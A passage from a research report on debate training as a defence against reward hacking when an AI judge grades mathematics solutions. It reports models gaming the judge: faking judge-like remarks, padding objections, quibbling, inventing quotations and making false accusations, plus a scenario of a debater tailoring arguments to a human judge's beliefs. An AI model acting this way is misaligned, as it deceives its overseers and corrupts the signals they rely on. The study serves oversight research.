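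Kenton and colleagues trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution, the judge voted on it eight times, and the model's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, a second copy of the model criticised the solution before the vote and received the remaining share as its reward. Training updated both copies but not the judge. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

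Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert remarks that appeared to come from the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge stayed about as good at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the model's accuracy held steady after peaking.

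Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with a critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without one. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. The stability probably matters more, because without the correct answers developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop training.

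Critics also learned to manipulate the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle error. Even with a limit, critics learned to quibble over the wording of problems. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no difference, because it got more reward for attacking them. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will manipulate the judge unless something restrains it.

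Rebuttals were more useful in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues than in those by Elasky and colleagues. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting the judge's replies to 50 words, the critic began to invent quotations and make false accusations. Letting the author reply to the critic made the judge more reliable and the trained model more accurate. A reply did not help with the normal judge.

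A further test suggests that being right and being convincing are separate skills. The researchers used the correct answers to reward the critic either for classifying solutions correctly or for persuading the judge of the truth. The critic soon learned to classify solutions but improved slowly at persuading the judge.

All of this concerns mathematics problems with a single correct final answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, gives maintainable code as an example of something automatic tests can't fully check. In such cases, a critic would find it easier to quibble, and a judge would find it harder to tell a quibble from a serious objection.

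### Long chains and repeated use

None of these four 2026 trials follows an answer through a long series of corrections. Carro and colleagues used three rounds of debate, and Jiang and colleagues allowed at most five turns. Elasky and colleagues found that one criticism was enough, but they did not pass a corrected solution to a new critic to see whether it would find more errors. Kenton and colleagues ran many training steps, but each solution had only one critic.

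The trials were too short to show how a long chain of judges would behave. Suppose each judge in a series read a new debate about the same question, then kept or changed the previous judge's answer. If they all corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones at the rates Carro and colleagues found for people, accuracy would tend towards 77%. At Claude Sonnet 4's rates, it would tend towards 63%, well below the 85% Claude achieved before any debate. Each projection is based on about 20 changed answers and assumes that later judges would respond to a new debate as the first ones did.

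Repeated use could also change the judge. Each person in the experiments by Carro and colleagues judged a single question, and the judge in Kenton's training runs could not learn. Someone who judged debates every day might learn to recognise common tricks, or might adopt the debaters' mistakes, as people adopted those of a biased face classifier after working with it. Carro and colleagues did not tell the debaters what each judge believed, but a system that argued before the same person for months could work that out and choose its arguments accordingly.
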